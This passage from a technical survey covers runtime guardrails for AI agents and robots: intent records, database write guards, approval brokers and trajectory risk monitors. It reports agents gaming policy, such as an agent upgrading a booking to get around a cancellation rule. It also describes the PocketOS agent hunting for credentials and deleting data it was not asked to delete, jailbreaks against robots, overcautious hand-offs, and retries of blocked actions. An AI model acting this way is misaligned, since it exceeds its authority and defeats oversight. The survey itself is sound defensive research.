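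The formulas can also miss the purpose of a rule. In one airline task, an unprotected agent upgraded a booking to business class to make it qualify for cancellation, a workaround that He and colleagues say the policy does not permit. Their eligibility formula checks whether an earlier lookup showed a business-class booking. An agent could therefore satisfy both cancellation formulas by upgrading the booking, looking it up again, and confirming that no flight had been flown. Compiling any company policy into code carries the same risk.

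### Deriving the expected steps from the instruction

RefineAct needs no policy document. GPT-4o-mini translates the user's instruction into a goal with parameters and constraints, written in the logic programming language Prolog. A second model breaks the goal into steps, each with a precondition and a result, and lists dangerous inputs such as a command that erases a whole disk. A Prolog program then checks each action the agent proposes.

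Batole and colleagues illustrate this with the instruction to transfer $500 to Alice if the user's balance exceeds $1,000. The derived plan has two steps:

1. Check the balance. Result: the balance is known.
2. Transfer $500 to Alice. Precondition: the balance is known. The user must confirm.

If the agent proposes the transfer first, RefineAct sends it back and identifies the missing step. But the steps omit the $1,000 threshold that appears in the translated goal. The precondition requires only a known balance, so a transfer from an account holding $600 would pass unless the user noticed the omission. Batole and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that the verifier will enforce a wrong translation as the rule.

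RefineAct can approve an action, approve it subject to confirmation, ask for a revision, or reject it. After a revision request or a rejection, the agent gets feedback and up to three attempts to propose something better. If those fail, the agent may go ahead with its last proposal, unless that proposal was to declare the task finished. A designer who needs to prevent an action would have to change this rule.

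Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% with the only baseline, an agent without verification, to 39% with RefineAct. The average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The paper names o1 as the agent's model in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another, so a stronger model may explain some of the gain.

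RefineAct sent back 27% of the 1,081 proposed actions for revision, mostly because the agent had skipped a step or tried to finish early. Agents recovered in 68% of these cases overall, and in 95% on software development tasks but only 51% on tasks with smart-home devices and robots, where preconditions depend on physical states. The whole process added about 20 seconds per task.

### Which method catches which failure

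| Failure | Progent | Soteria | RefineAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful | Only with fixed rules added by hand, since it assumes an honest user | If the request breaks a company rule | If the translating model recognises the danger |
| The agent misreads the request | If the mistaken call needs a permission the task does not | Only if the mistaken action breaks a company rule | If the derived steps capture the right meaning |
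| The agent exceeds the request | Yes, unless the policy is too broad | If the extra action breaks a rule, or in strict mode | If the action matches a dangerous pattern or comes too early |
| The agent obeys retrieved text | Yes, unless someone approves the new permission | If the resulting action breaks a rule, or in strict mode | Possibly, but the ToolEmu experiment did not measure this |

Misreading is the hardest of the four to catch, because cancelling the wrong reservation can satisfy every company rule and all three methods rely on a language model to interpret the request. A separate model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the agent. Soteria is best suited to harmful requests, because its rules come from the company and stay the same whatever the customer asks. Progent can provide similar protection through fixed policies that take priority over the ones it generates.

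### Who should write the record

Some guardrails, including those of He and Yu and of Joos and Pradel, use the agent's own account of what it is doing. This account can expose mistakes where the action doesn't match the stated reason. But it is weak evidence that the action is authorized, because whatever misled the agent about the action is likely to have misled it about the reason too. For example, an agent that has mistaken Eve's instruction for the user's can say it will forward the inbox as requested and then forward it, so the check finds no mismatch.

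The same thing can happen without an attacker. Abdelwahab points out that an agent works from its interpretation of the task, and that interpretation can drift. If the agent also writes the record, the record drifts along with the interpretation.

The gate should therefore build the record from the user's own message, the identity and role held by the login system, and the organisation's rules, because neither the agent nor an outsider can change these sources. It should do this before the agent reads any outside data. Progent writes its first policy this way, and RefineAct derives its steps from the instruction at the start of the task. The list of tools has to be trustworthy too, because most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

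The agent's declaration is still a good reason to block an action when it states a purpose outside the record. It is a poor reason to allow one, even if an accurate learned judge finds that the stated purpose is within the record.

### The PocketOS task as an intent record

Crane describes the task only as routine work in the staging environment, so any record has to be a reconstruction. A plausible one is:

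| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | A PocketOS developer | Login to the coding tool |
| Goal | Finish the assigned work in staging | The developer's message |
| Permitted targets | Staging code and services, using credentials issued for staging | Project settings |
| Required condition | An explicit request before any deletion of stored data | Company rule |
| Forbidden effects | Changes to production, and use of the domain token for anything except domains | Company rule |

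Trying to log in and stopping when the credentials did not match both fall within this record. It is less clear whether searching unrelated files for a token does. Coding agents read many files, so a record that forbade reading unrelated ones would constantly block legitimate actions. A narrower rule against looking for credentials elsewhere would have caught the agent at this point.

The request to Railway violated both the required condition and the limit on the domain token, and a gate could have detected this using only the request and the record.

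The entry about production would have been less useful than the ban on unrequested deletions, which works without information about the environment. The command identified the volume only by a string of characters, so the gate would have needed such information to check whether the volume belonged to production.

The record should also word the required condition in terms of the effect, deletion of stored data, whatever command produces it. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history, unless the user asked for them. A program that enforced that rule literally would have allowed the agent's web request.

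### When to ask and when to refuse

Progent's guarantee depends on a clear request. Shi and colleagues note that an ambiguous request may lead to a policy that grants more permissions than the task needs. Bensalem and colleagues propose returning a plan for clarification if its problem is recoverable and blocking it otherwise. The designer must still decide which problems count as recoverable.

The gate can decide whether to ask the user or refuse by checking whether any answer could make the action permissible. If a customer has two reservations and asks to cancel "my booking", the agent should ask which one. If the airline's rules forbid cancelling either, the gate should refuse. If the requester lacks the authority to approve the action, the gate should refuse or send the question to someone who has it.

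An agent can often investigate an ambiguous request before asking the user about it. If told to clean up a disk, for example, it can first list large and temporary files, provided it has permission to read them, and ask before deleting any. The user can then choose which files to delete instead of defining "clean" in advance.

An agent that is too cautious can fail to complete tasks. In He and colleagues' retail tasks, the unprotected Opus made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it explicitly handed 23 tasks to a person. In one of those 23, it identified the customer, the order and the replacement product, then transferred the customer without making the exchange. With Soteria's plan, it made the exchange.

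When the gate asks the user a question, it should show the action, not only the agent's description of it. RefineAct's confirmation step shows the exact tool call and the reason for asking, and approval covers that call alone. Crane adds that an agent must not be able to complete the confirmation for a destructive operation, and suggests sending it by text message or email. Email would not be safe if the agent can read the user's inbox. If the user replies by changing the goal, the gate should update the record from that reply, not from the agent's summary of it.

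## Checking the state of the world before each action

To apply the PocketOS intent record's ban on production changes, a gate would have had to look up which environment the volume belonged to. An environment check consists of such lookups and a rule about which answers permit the action. The gate may get an uncertain answer, and a correct answer may go out of date before the action takes effect.

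### The conditions an agent may work in

Bensalem and colleagues define the operational design domain as a set of world states, W_ODD, within the set W of all states the agent could meet. They describe it along five dimensions. The physical, perceptual and contextual ones follow earlier definitions of such domains. They added governance and social context because an agent works inside an institution: a robot may be physically able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when the hospital forbids it. Their examples mostly concern robots, but each dimension has a counterpart in software:

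| Dimension | Care-home robot | Coding or office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Layout, obstacles | Production or staging, presence of a backup |
| Perceptual | Working sensors, enough light | Whether the gate has read the latest version of a record |
| Contextual | Time of day, number of people, closed rooms | Business hours, a release freeze, someone else editing the record |
| Governance | Who may authorise what, and where | Scope of the credential, approvals still in force |
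| Social | Privacy, restricted roles | Personal data that the requester may not see |

The designer has to word these conditions carefully. PocketOS had backups, so a check for "backup present" would have passed. The check should require a copy that the action can't reach.

Being inside the domain permits an agent to work, but not always with full freedom. Bensalem and colleagues set the degree of freedom with an autonomy envelope:

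E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

Here ŵ is the estimated state of the world, L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is how far the agent may go before its next checkpoint. For a coding agent, a designer might choose settings like these (the numbers are only illustrative):

| Estimated state | L | Π | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging, with a separate backup | Acts alone | All project tools | 50 calls |
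| Production, in business hours | Needs approval for each change | Everything except deletion | 5 calls |
| Production, at night | Only proposes changes | Reading and testing | 5 calls |
| Unknown environment | Only proposes changes | Reading | 1 call |

If conditions get worse during a task, the gate must narrow the envelope. The checkpoint also limits the damage from a wrong estimate, because the agent can make at most five calls before the gate checks again when H = 5.

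### Turning an uncertain reading into a verdict

In Bensalem and colleagues' design, a monitor turns sensor data, ξ, into the estimate ŵ and a risk score. The score is in effect the probability that the true state, w, lies outside the domain:

R = P(w ∉ W_ODD | ξ)

The designer uses this score to set safety margins and thresholds. The verdict is either yes or no, and the same estimate always gets the same verdict. Bensalem and colleagues call this an engineering choice, made so that auditors can reproduce decisions. The verdict can still be wrong, particularly if conditions have drifted from those in which the designer certified the system.

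A cautious threshold leads to false blocks. Suppose the care-home robot may use a corridor only if the light is at least 50 lux, and its sensor can be wrong by up to 10 lux either way. To keep the robot out of every corridor that is too dark, the gate must require a reading of 60 lux. It will then refuse some corridors that are bright enough, including a few as bright as 69 lux. A more accurate sensor reduces these false blocks. If the error were at most 2 lux, the gate could require a reading of 52 lux and would never refuse a corridor brighter than 54 lux.

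Software agents often deal with exact facts, such as whether an order is marked as delivered. For them, the main uncertainty is whether the fact is still true.

### The gap between the check and the action

A gate checks one state of the world, and the action takes effect in a later one. Let P(u, s) mean that the conditions for action u hold in state s. If the gate checks state s₁ and the action takes effect in state s₂, harm can follow when

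P(u, s₁) is true but P(u, s₂) is false.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. In its classic form, a program checks that a file is safe to open, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. The gap between check and use is much longer with agents, because a model may take several seconds to choose its next step and a person may take hours to approve it.

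Relying on an agent to look again can fail, even when it is reminded to. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing a fact after an agent had seen it. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment whose location changed partway through. It succeeded in none of 16 runs when the final page showed nothing extra, in 2 of 16 when the page included a reminder to check and a link to the record, and in 15 of 16 when the page displayed the current location.

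In a second task, approving insurance claims, Opus 5 checked again without prompting and succeeded in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of ten runs, and in nine of ten when the page showed the current policy. This improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Whether an agent notices a change evidently depends on the model and the task, so the gate should fetch the current value itself.

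### Guards at the moment of writing

A gate can respond to the gap in three ways. It can repeat its check just before acting. It can require that the record's version number hasn't changed since the agent read it. Or it can test only the facts that make the action safe, as part of the same database operation that makes the change.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compare these guards. In their main example, an agent wants to promote a data snapshot, meaning that it will mark the snapshot as the one to use. The snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, policy allows the promotion, and its version number is 17. Before the agent's write arrives, one of three things happens:

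| Change before the write | New version | Still safe? | Global counter | Version guard | Fact guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails | 18 | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit field is updated | 18 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone writes a monitoring note elsewhere | 17 | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The global counter goes up whenever anything in the system changes. The version guard responds only to changes in the snapshot's own record, but it can't distinguish the audit update from the failed validation, because both raise the version to 18. The fact guard can. In simplified form, its write is:

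```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'S' AND validation = 'PASSED'
  AND promoted = false AND policy = 'ALLOWED'
  AND integrity = 'OK'
```

The database tests the conditions and makes the change in one step, so no other write to that record can come between them.

Zheng, Long and colleagues built 16 operations of this kind, covering job scheduling, data pipelines, storage and access control, and paired each harmful change with a harmless one. They ran the operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and had a second program make its change exactly between the check and the write. Each guard faced the same 3,520 scripted decisions, of which 1,600 involved a harmless change:

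| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check again, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global counter | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Fact guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Checking again achieved nothing in this test, because the change was deliberately timed to come after the second check. In another test, up to 16 programs made changes at random moments. At most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe with a second check, compared with up to 66% of unguarded writes. A second check therefore helps against accidents, but much less against an attacker who can choose when to make the change.

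The version guard wrongly blocks more attempts when more of the changes are harmless. With 16 programs writing, it wrongly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. Both guards took less than 0.2 milliseconds in the scripted test, so speed is not a reason to prefer the version guard.

The guard must also use a version number it recorded itself, rather than one supplied by the model. Zheng, Long and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open-weight models, each of which included an expected version number. When the guard relied on that number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 44% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different version from the one it had been shown, and sometimes the wrong number matched the new version, so the write went through. When the guard used its own recorded version, no unsafe writes occurred.

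An agent may retry a blocked action, but a good explanation of the block makes this less likely. In a further test where every retry would have been unsafe, agents retried after 48.2% of blocks when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6% when they saw the true current state, to 5.2% when they also learned that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when they learned which one. The guard still has to stop the remaining attempts.

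### Conditions outside the record

The fact guard checks only the conditions that someone has written down. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested five further hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it. The fact guard let all five through. The version guard blocked three of them because they altered the record. It is cruder, but it can catch a danger that nobody foresaw. For a rare and irreversible action, a designer might reasonably use both guards and accept the extra false blocks.

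Both guards missed the other two hazards, which were changes in other tables. In one, an agent sets out to delete an unused file, but another program adds a reference to it just before the deletion. Making the delete command also search for references was not enough. When the other program was still adding its reference, the search missed it, and all 100 deletions in the test were unsafe. Requiring both the agent and the other program to lock the file's record before proceeding made the deletions safe and added about 0.2 milliseconds.

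The refund example in Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, raises the same problem. An agent proposes an £80 refund under a limit of £100 and waits for approval. Their system, ATR, stores the conditions that justify the refund and the facts each one depends on. When a fact changes, it rechecks only the affected conditions and chooses one of four responses:

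- Keep: the limit falls to £90, so the refund is still allowed.
- Refresh: the customer's display name changes, so ATR updates the name and proceeds.
- Replan: a correction to the record says the product was not defective, so the agent must reconsider.
- Block: the limit falls to £50, or another worker has already paid the refund.

ATR also blocks an action if it can't verify a condition about safety, authority or an irreversible effect. It matched the intended response in all 210,000 test runs, but these were repetitions of 15 cases with handwritten rules. The tests show that ATR applied its rules correctly, but they don't show whether anyone can write complete rules for a real business.

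The refund limit is in a policy record, separate from the order. Lyu and colleagues approved a refund, lowered the limit, and then let the refund proceed. A guard that compared only the order's version allowed the refund in all 100 repetitions, while one that also compared the policy's version, in the same operation, rejected it every time. If the two records are in different companies' systems, a single operation usually can't cover both. The guard then needs some form of reservation that keeps the limit from changing until the refund goes through. If no reservation is available, Lyu and colleagues recommend blocking irreversible actions.

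In another test, leaving out 1%, 5% or 10% of the critical links between facts and conditions caused ATR to allow about the same percentage of unsafe actions. Each of those actions depended on a single link, so nothing else could catch the error.

### Tools and web pages that offer no guard

Many tools have no equivalent of a conditional write. Lilienthal and Hong looked for races in the AgentDojo tasks in *Mind the Gap* (2025). Of the 66 ordinary tasks that needed at least two tool calls, they judged that 56 could go wrong if something changed between calls. They labelled the tasks by hand and did not stage attacks, so the figure counts tasks with possible races, not successful attacks.

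Their automatic detector used GPT-4o to identify risky pairs of tools from their descriptions alone. It found at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences, and 14% when run on the sequences the agent actually planned. Combining two calls into one tool worked better, reducing the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks. This makes a race less likely but still possible. With all their defences together, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%.

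Web pages are harder still, because they change by themselves while the agent is thinking. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. In one test, the user wants a ticket for at most $600. The agent sees a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. All ten agents failed this test and every other test with a changing value or a time limit. Three of them handled layout changes, such as an advertisement sliding over a button, because they selected the button by its identity in the page's code rather than its position on the screen.

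A warning in the system prompt made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues then gave one agent a monitor that recorded changes to the page while the model was computing its next action, and cancelled the action if there were any. The monitor reduced the agent's failures from 14 out of 14 cases to none, and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click. If the agent's thinking time is equally likely to be anything from a to b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds, an attacker who schedules one change has at best a chance of

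w / (b − a)

That is about 2.6% with thinking times between 10 and 15 seconds. The attack succeeded twice in one set of 1,000 real trials and three times in another.

Like a version guard, the monitor can needlessly stop an action because of an unrelated change, such as a new advertisement. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers should let an agent submit a click with a condition, such as the identity of the button, and carry out the click only if the condition still holds. This check would be similar to the fact guard.

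### Approvals that expire

An approval can also go out of date. In an example from *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026), an agent gets permission to open a firewall port for part of a network, but someone shuts down that part before the agent acts. In the paper's design, permission is a signed certificate that specifies the exact operation, the evidence behind the approval, a period of validity, the policy version, and a number that works only once. The agent has no credentials for changing production systems, so it must present the certificate to a broker. This separate program checks the certificate, obtains a temporary credential for that one operation, and performs it.

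Before acting, the broker compares the evidence in the certificate, E, with the live state, S:

distance(project(E), project(S)) ≤ ε

The function "project" keeps only the facts relevant to the operation, and ε is the amount of drift the policy tolerates. The designer's choice of facts and ε determines whether the check acts more like a version guard or a fact guard. With ε = 0, the broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload whose background changes included edits to descriptions and tags.

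An administrator can also cancel approvals before they expire by raising a shared counter. Each certificate carries the counter's value from when it was issued, and the broker accepts the certificate only if the counter still has that value. Raising the counter cancels every outstanding certificate at once, so this method is better suited to an emergency than to cancelling a single mistaken approval. The broker took at most 5.2 seconds to start rejecting the old certificates, because it refreshed its copy of the counter every five seconds. If the broker can't reach the service that keeps the counter, it soon rejects everything.

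The whole process added a median of 28 milliseconds to changes in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, and 137 milliseconds to firewall changes on Amazon's cloud. Reading the live state took up much of this time. The state can still change after the broker reads it, because the broker then fetches a credential, which took about 47 milliseconds on Amazon's cloud, before it makes the change. He and Yu add that the cloud provider may return an old state. The design also requires the provider to refuse all other credentials an agent might use, because an agent could bypass the broker with a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS.

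### Rules drawn from a robot's map

A robot's safety rules are often too general to test directly. For example, the actions forbidden by "do not harm humans" depend on who is nearby and what the robot can do. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) presents RoboGuard, which turns such rules into specific restrictions as the robot explores.

In RoboGuard, the robot builds a map of regions, the paths between them, and the objects and people in each. A separate language model receives the map, the general rules and a list of the robot's functions, but never the user's request, so a malicious user can't prompt it directly. It reasons through each rule and writes restrictions in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on the order of events. If a person is in region 2, for example, a restriction might forbid the command goto(region_2). Ordinary software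 then checks the robot's plan against the restrictions step by step. If the plan satisfies them all, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that does satisfy them.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto someone. In simulation, the unprotected robot accepted 1.3% of the requests when asked plainly and 92.3% when the prompts were designed to defeat the planning model's safety training. RoboGuard reduced the 92.3% to 2.3%. An attacker who could see the map and RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none with it. The robot completed every safe task in both settings.

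The remaining failures came from errors in the restrictions, because the software enforces whatever the model writes. The model sometimes missed a danger, such as the possibility of using a hammer as a weapon. When it wrote restrictions without first reasoning through the rules, the share of attacks that succeeded in an office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

In one RoboGuard trial, a user told a robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to restrict and let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a restriction that kept it away from them, whereas a single check at the start would have approved the whole task.

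The same trial reveals a weakness that Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge: RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and if the sensors miss a person, it adds no restriction for that person. Bensalem and colleagues object that RoboGuard uses the map to restrict particular actions but does not separately decide whether the robot should be operating at all. This matters most when a camera fails, because the map may then show fewer objects and lead RoboGuard to impose fewer restrictions, whereas a check of the perceptual dimension would stop or slow the robot.

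## Checking where the trajectory leads

A run can end in harm even if the gate correctly approved every action in it. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer emails and then sends its team a summary through an outside email service. Each step is a normal part of the task, but the message includes raw customer data.

A gate that tracks where data goes, as ActPlane does, could stop this leak at the last step without predicting anything.

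Other failures become unavoidable before the last step. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) gave a shopping agent a cart of seven items worth $469.89, a budget of $50, and time to remove only five items before checkout. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The third removal raised the lowest total the agent could still reach from $31.46 to $50.99, which was over budget. The agent checked out at $118.98. Every removal was permitted and brought the total closer to the budget, so checking each one on its own would have given no reason to block it.

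A trajectory check therefore has to measure how close a run is to failure, predict where it is heading, or both.

### Measuring the distance from a violation

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about measurements over time, such as "always stay at least half a metre from people" or "stop within ten seconds of a yellow light". A monitor can report whether the robot has broken such a rule, but it can also report a robustness margin, the smallest distance from violation along the trajectory. For the rule about people, the margin is

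ρ = min over t of (d(t) − d_min)

where d(t) is the distance to the nearest person at time t and d_min is the minimum allowed. If d_min is 0.5 metres and the robot measures distances of 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1 metres, the margin is 0.3 metres.

In the architecture of Bensalem and colleagues, a fallback takes over if this margin becomes negative. On a measured trajectory, the margin becomes negative only once the robot is already too close. To prevent the violation, the designer has to make the fallback take over while the margin is still positive, or have the system calculate the margin for a predicted trajectory. The prediction requires a model of how the robot and the people will move.

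A positive threshold is hard to choose when a rule combines quantities with different units. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) tested REDriver, an earlier driving monitor that warns when the margin falls below a threshold. In a simulation where a car failed to stop for a yellow light, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 gave no advance warning, while 1.2 gave 15.84 seconds. The researchers attribute this to the mixed units, because 0.4 may refer to metres of distance or kilometres per hour of speed. Rescaling the quantities would help, but they consider it far from simple.

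### Slowing down before the boundary

A control barrier function limits how fast a machine may approach a violation. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller must then choose actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. If the machine starts inside the safe set and always obeys this condition, it never leaves.

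Suppose a robot drives straight towards a person who is standing still. Let h = d − d_min, and let α(h) = a·h for some constant a. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed, v, so dh/dt = −v. The condition becomes

−v ≥ −a(d − d_min), or v ≤ a(d − d_min)

With a = 1 per second and d_min = 0.5 metres, the robot may travel at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only up to 0.3 metres per second when it is 0.8 metres away. If it always drives at the limit, its distance from the 0.5-metre boundary shrinks by about 63% each second, so it approaches the boundary without crossing it.

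Ames and colleagues calculate the permitted command nearest to the planned one, so the controller changes the plan as little as possible. Here that command is the lower of the planned speed and the limit. In the care home's dim corridor, where the environment check has already capped the speed at 0.4 metres per second, the barrier would not lower the speed further until the robot came within 0.9 metres of someone.

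If the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the limit becomes a(d − d_min) − w. At a distance of 0.8 metres and a walking speed of 1 metre per second, the limit is −0.7 metres per second, so the robot has to back away.

The calculation assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose it can brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. From 1.5 metres per second it needs 2.25 metres to stop, so a robot that obeyed the simple limit at a distance of 2 metres would hit the person. Ames and colleagues' remedy is to pick an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking hard, and to define h as the smallest margin the machine would have if it began that manoeuvre now:

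h = d − d_min − v²/(2b)

Here b is the maximum braking rate. Keeping h at or above zero lowers the speed limit at 2 metres to about 1.2 metres per second.

Sensor errors also weaken the guarantee, but by an amount the designer can calculate. If the sensor overstates every distance by 0.2 metres, a robot following the original limit will get as close as 0.3 metres to a stationary person instead of 0.5. More generally, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. Ames and colleagues add that if noise pushes the machine outside the safe set, the same condition drives it back.

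Bensalem and colleagues give a barrier function priority over a simulated forecast when the two conflict, because the barrier's correction doesn't require an accurate simulator, though it still depends on the equations of motion and the sensors.

### Learning the risk from past runs

ProbGuard, the monitor that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built, estimates the chance of a violation from records of earlier runs, so it needs no equations of motion. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

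The designer first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often earlier runs moved from one state to another, and estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

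where n_ij is the number of such moves, n_i is the number of moves out of state i, and k_i is the number of next states that the designer considers possible. Adding one to each count keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because nobody has seen it. If a possible move never occurred in 20 departures from a state with three possible successors, its estimated probability is 1/23, or about 4%.

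The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Before each decision, ProbGuard looks up the probability that a run in the current state will stay safe. If the probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes.

A small chain shows how the calculation works. Suppose a run in a normal state stays normal with probability 0.2, becomes risky with probability 0.1 and finishes with probability 0.7. From a risky state, it returns to normal with probability 0.5, becomes unsafe with probability 0.3 and finishes with probability 0.2. Let N and R be the chances of ever becoming unsafe from the normal and risky states. Then

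N = 0.2N + 0.1R
R = 0.5N + 0.3

The first equation gives N = 0.125R. Substituting this into the second gives R = 0.32, so N = 0.04. The chances of staying safe are 0.96 from the normal state and 0.68 from the risky one. With θ = 0.7, the monitor would intervene as soon as the run became risky, but with θ = 0.5 it would intervene only once the run was already unsafe.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 30 recorded runs for each task. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue:

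| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all the unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent instead preserved far more of the work, but the agent could ignore the warning, so ProbGuard only advises the agent in this mode.

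Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tried ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system that contains no language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before, at θ = 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive.

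Thirty runs are too few for a formal guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that a household task needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs to give 95% confidence that the estimated risk is within ten percentage points of the true risk. Even that guarantee assumes the states capture everything relevant to what happens next. If the stove is more dangerous with oil in the pan and no state records the oil, more runs won't correct the estimate.

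### A chain for software agents

Dhodapkar and Pishori built a similar chain for office and coding agents. Its states depend on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules turn these facts into five risk levels, from safe to violated. The researchers learned the chain from 285 runs of Claude Sonnet and tested it on 72 others. The monitor caught 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model judging each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

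Much of this success may reflect the kind of task the agent was doing, because the monitor uses a separate chain for each of four kinds and their violation rates differed widely. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging runs. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run without examining any actions would have caught 97% of all violations and flagged 12% of the safe runs. The published figures are therefore weak evidence that the chains can distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones of the same kind.

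Some of the labelled violations may also not be real ones. The labelling rules count a violation when an agent reads sensitive data and then sends an email, whatever the email contains. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some agents may have removed the sensitive parts first.

They also report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised for long enough. This follows from their chain having no state for finishing the task. An unsafe outcome would also be certain in the small chain above if its "finish" moves were removed. Because real agents do finish, Dhodapkar and Pishori base their warnings on the chance of a violation within a limited number of steps.

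### Predicting the next state with a neural network

A neural network can learn a summary of the run instead of using states chosen by a designer. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), built for tool-using agents, contains a world model, a network trained to predict how a situation will change after an action.

At each step, DreamGuard uses a frozen language model to convert the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A smaller network uses these to update its summary of the run and predict what the summary would be after the action. DreamGuard calculates two scores from this prediction. The first estimates whether the action would cause immediate harm, and the second estimates whether the run is building up to harm. To train the second score, Lin and colleagues set a target of 1 for the harmful step and the step before it, about 0.51 for two steps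 before the harmful step, and about 0.26 for three steps before.

DreamGuard averages the second score over recent steps, so that weak signs accumulate, and combines it with the first. It then chooses a verdict:

- Block the action if the immediate score reaches a high threshold.
- Otherwise, hold it if the combined score reaches a second threshold.
- Otherwise, let it pass.

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using safe runs from the SafetyDrift collection, and kept them unchanged when they tested DreamGuard on three other benchmarks:

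| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| ASB | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The false alarms on AgentDojo suggest that the thresholds transfer poorly to unfamiliar tasks. The middle column also overstates prevention, because it counts a flag anywhere in the run, even after the harmful action. On ASSE-Security, a collection of attacks such as data leaks and credential abuse, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful step in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. Some of the remaining flags came at the harmful step itself, when a gate could still block it.

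Prediction contributed to these results. When Lin and colleagues scored the present state instead of the predicted one, their method flagged 25.4% of safe ASSE-Security runs, up from 9.8%, and slightly fewer unsafe runs.

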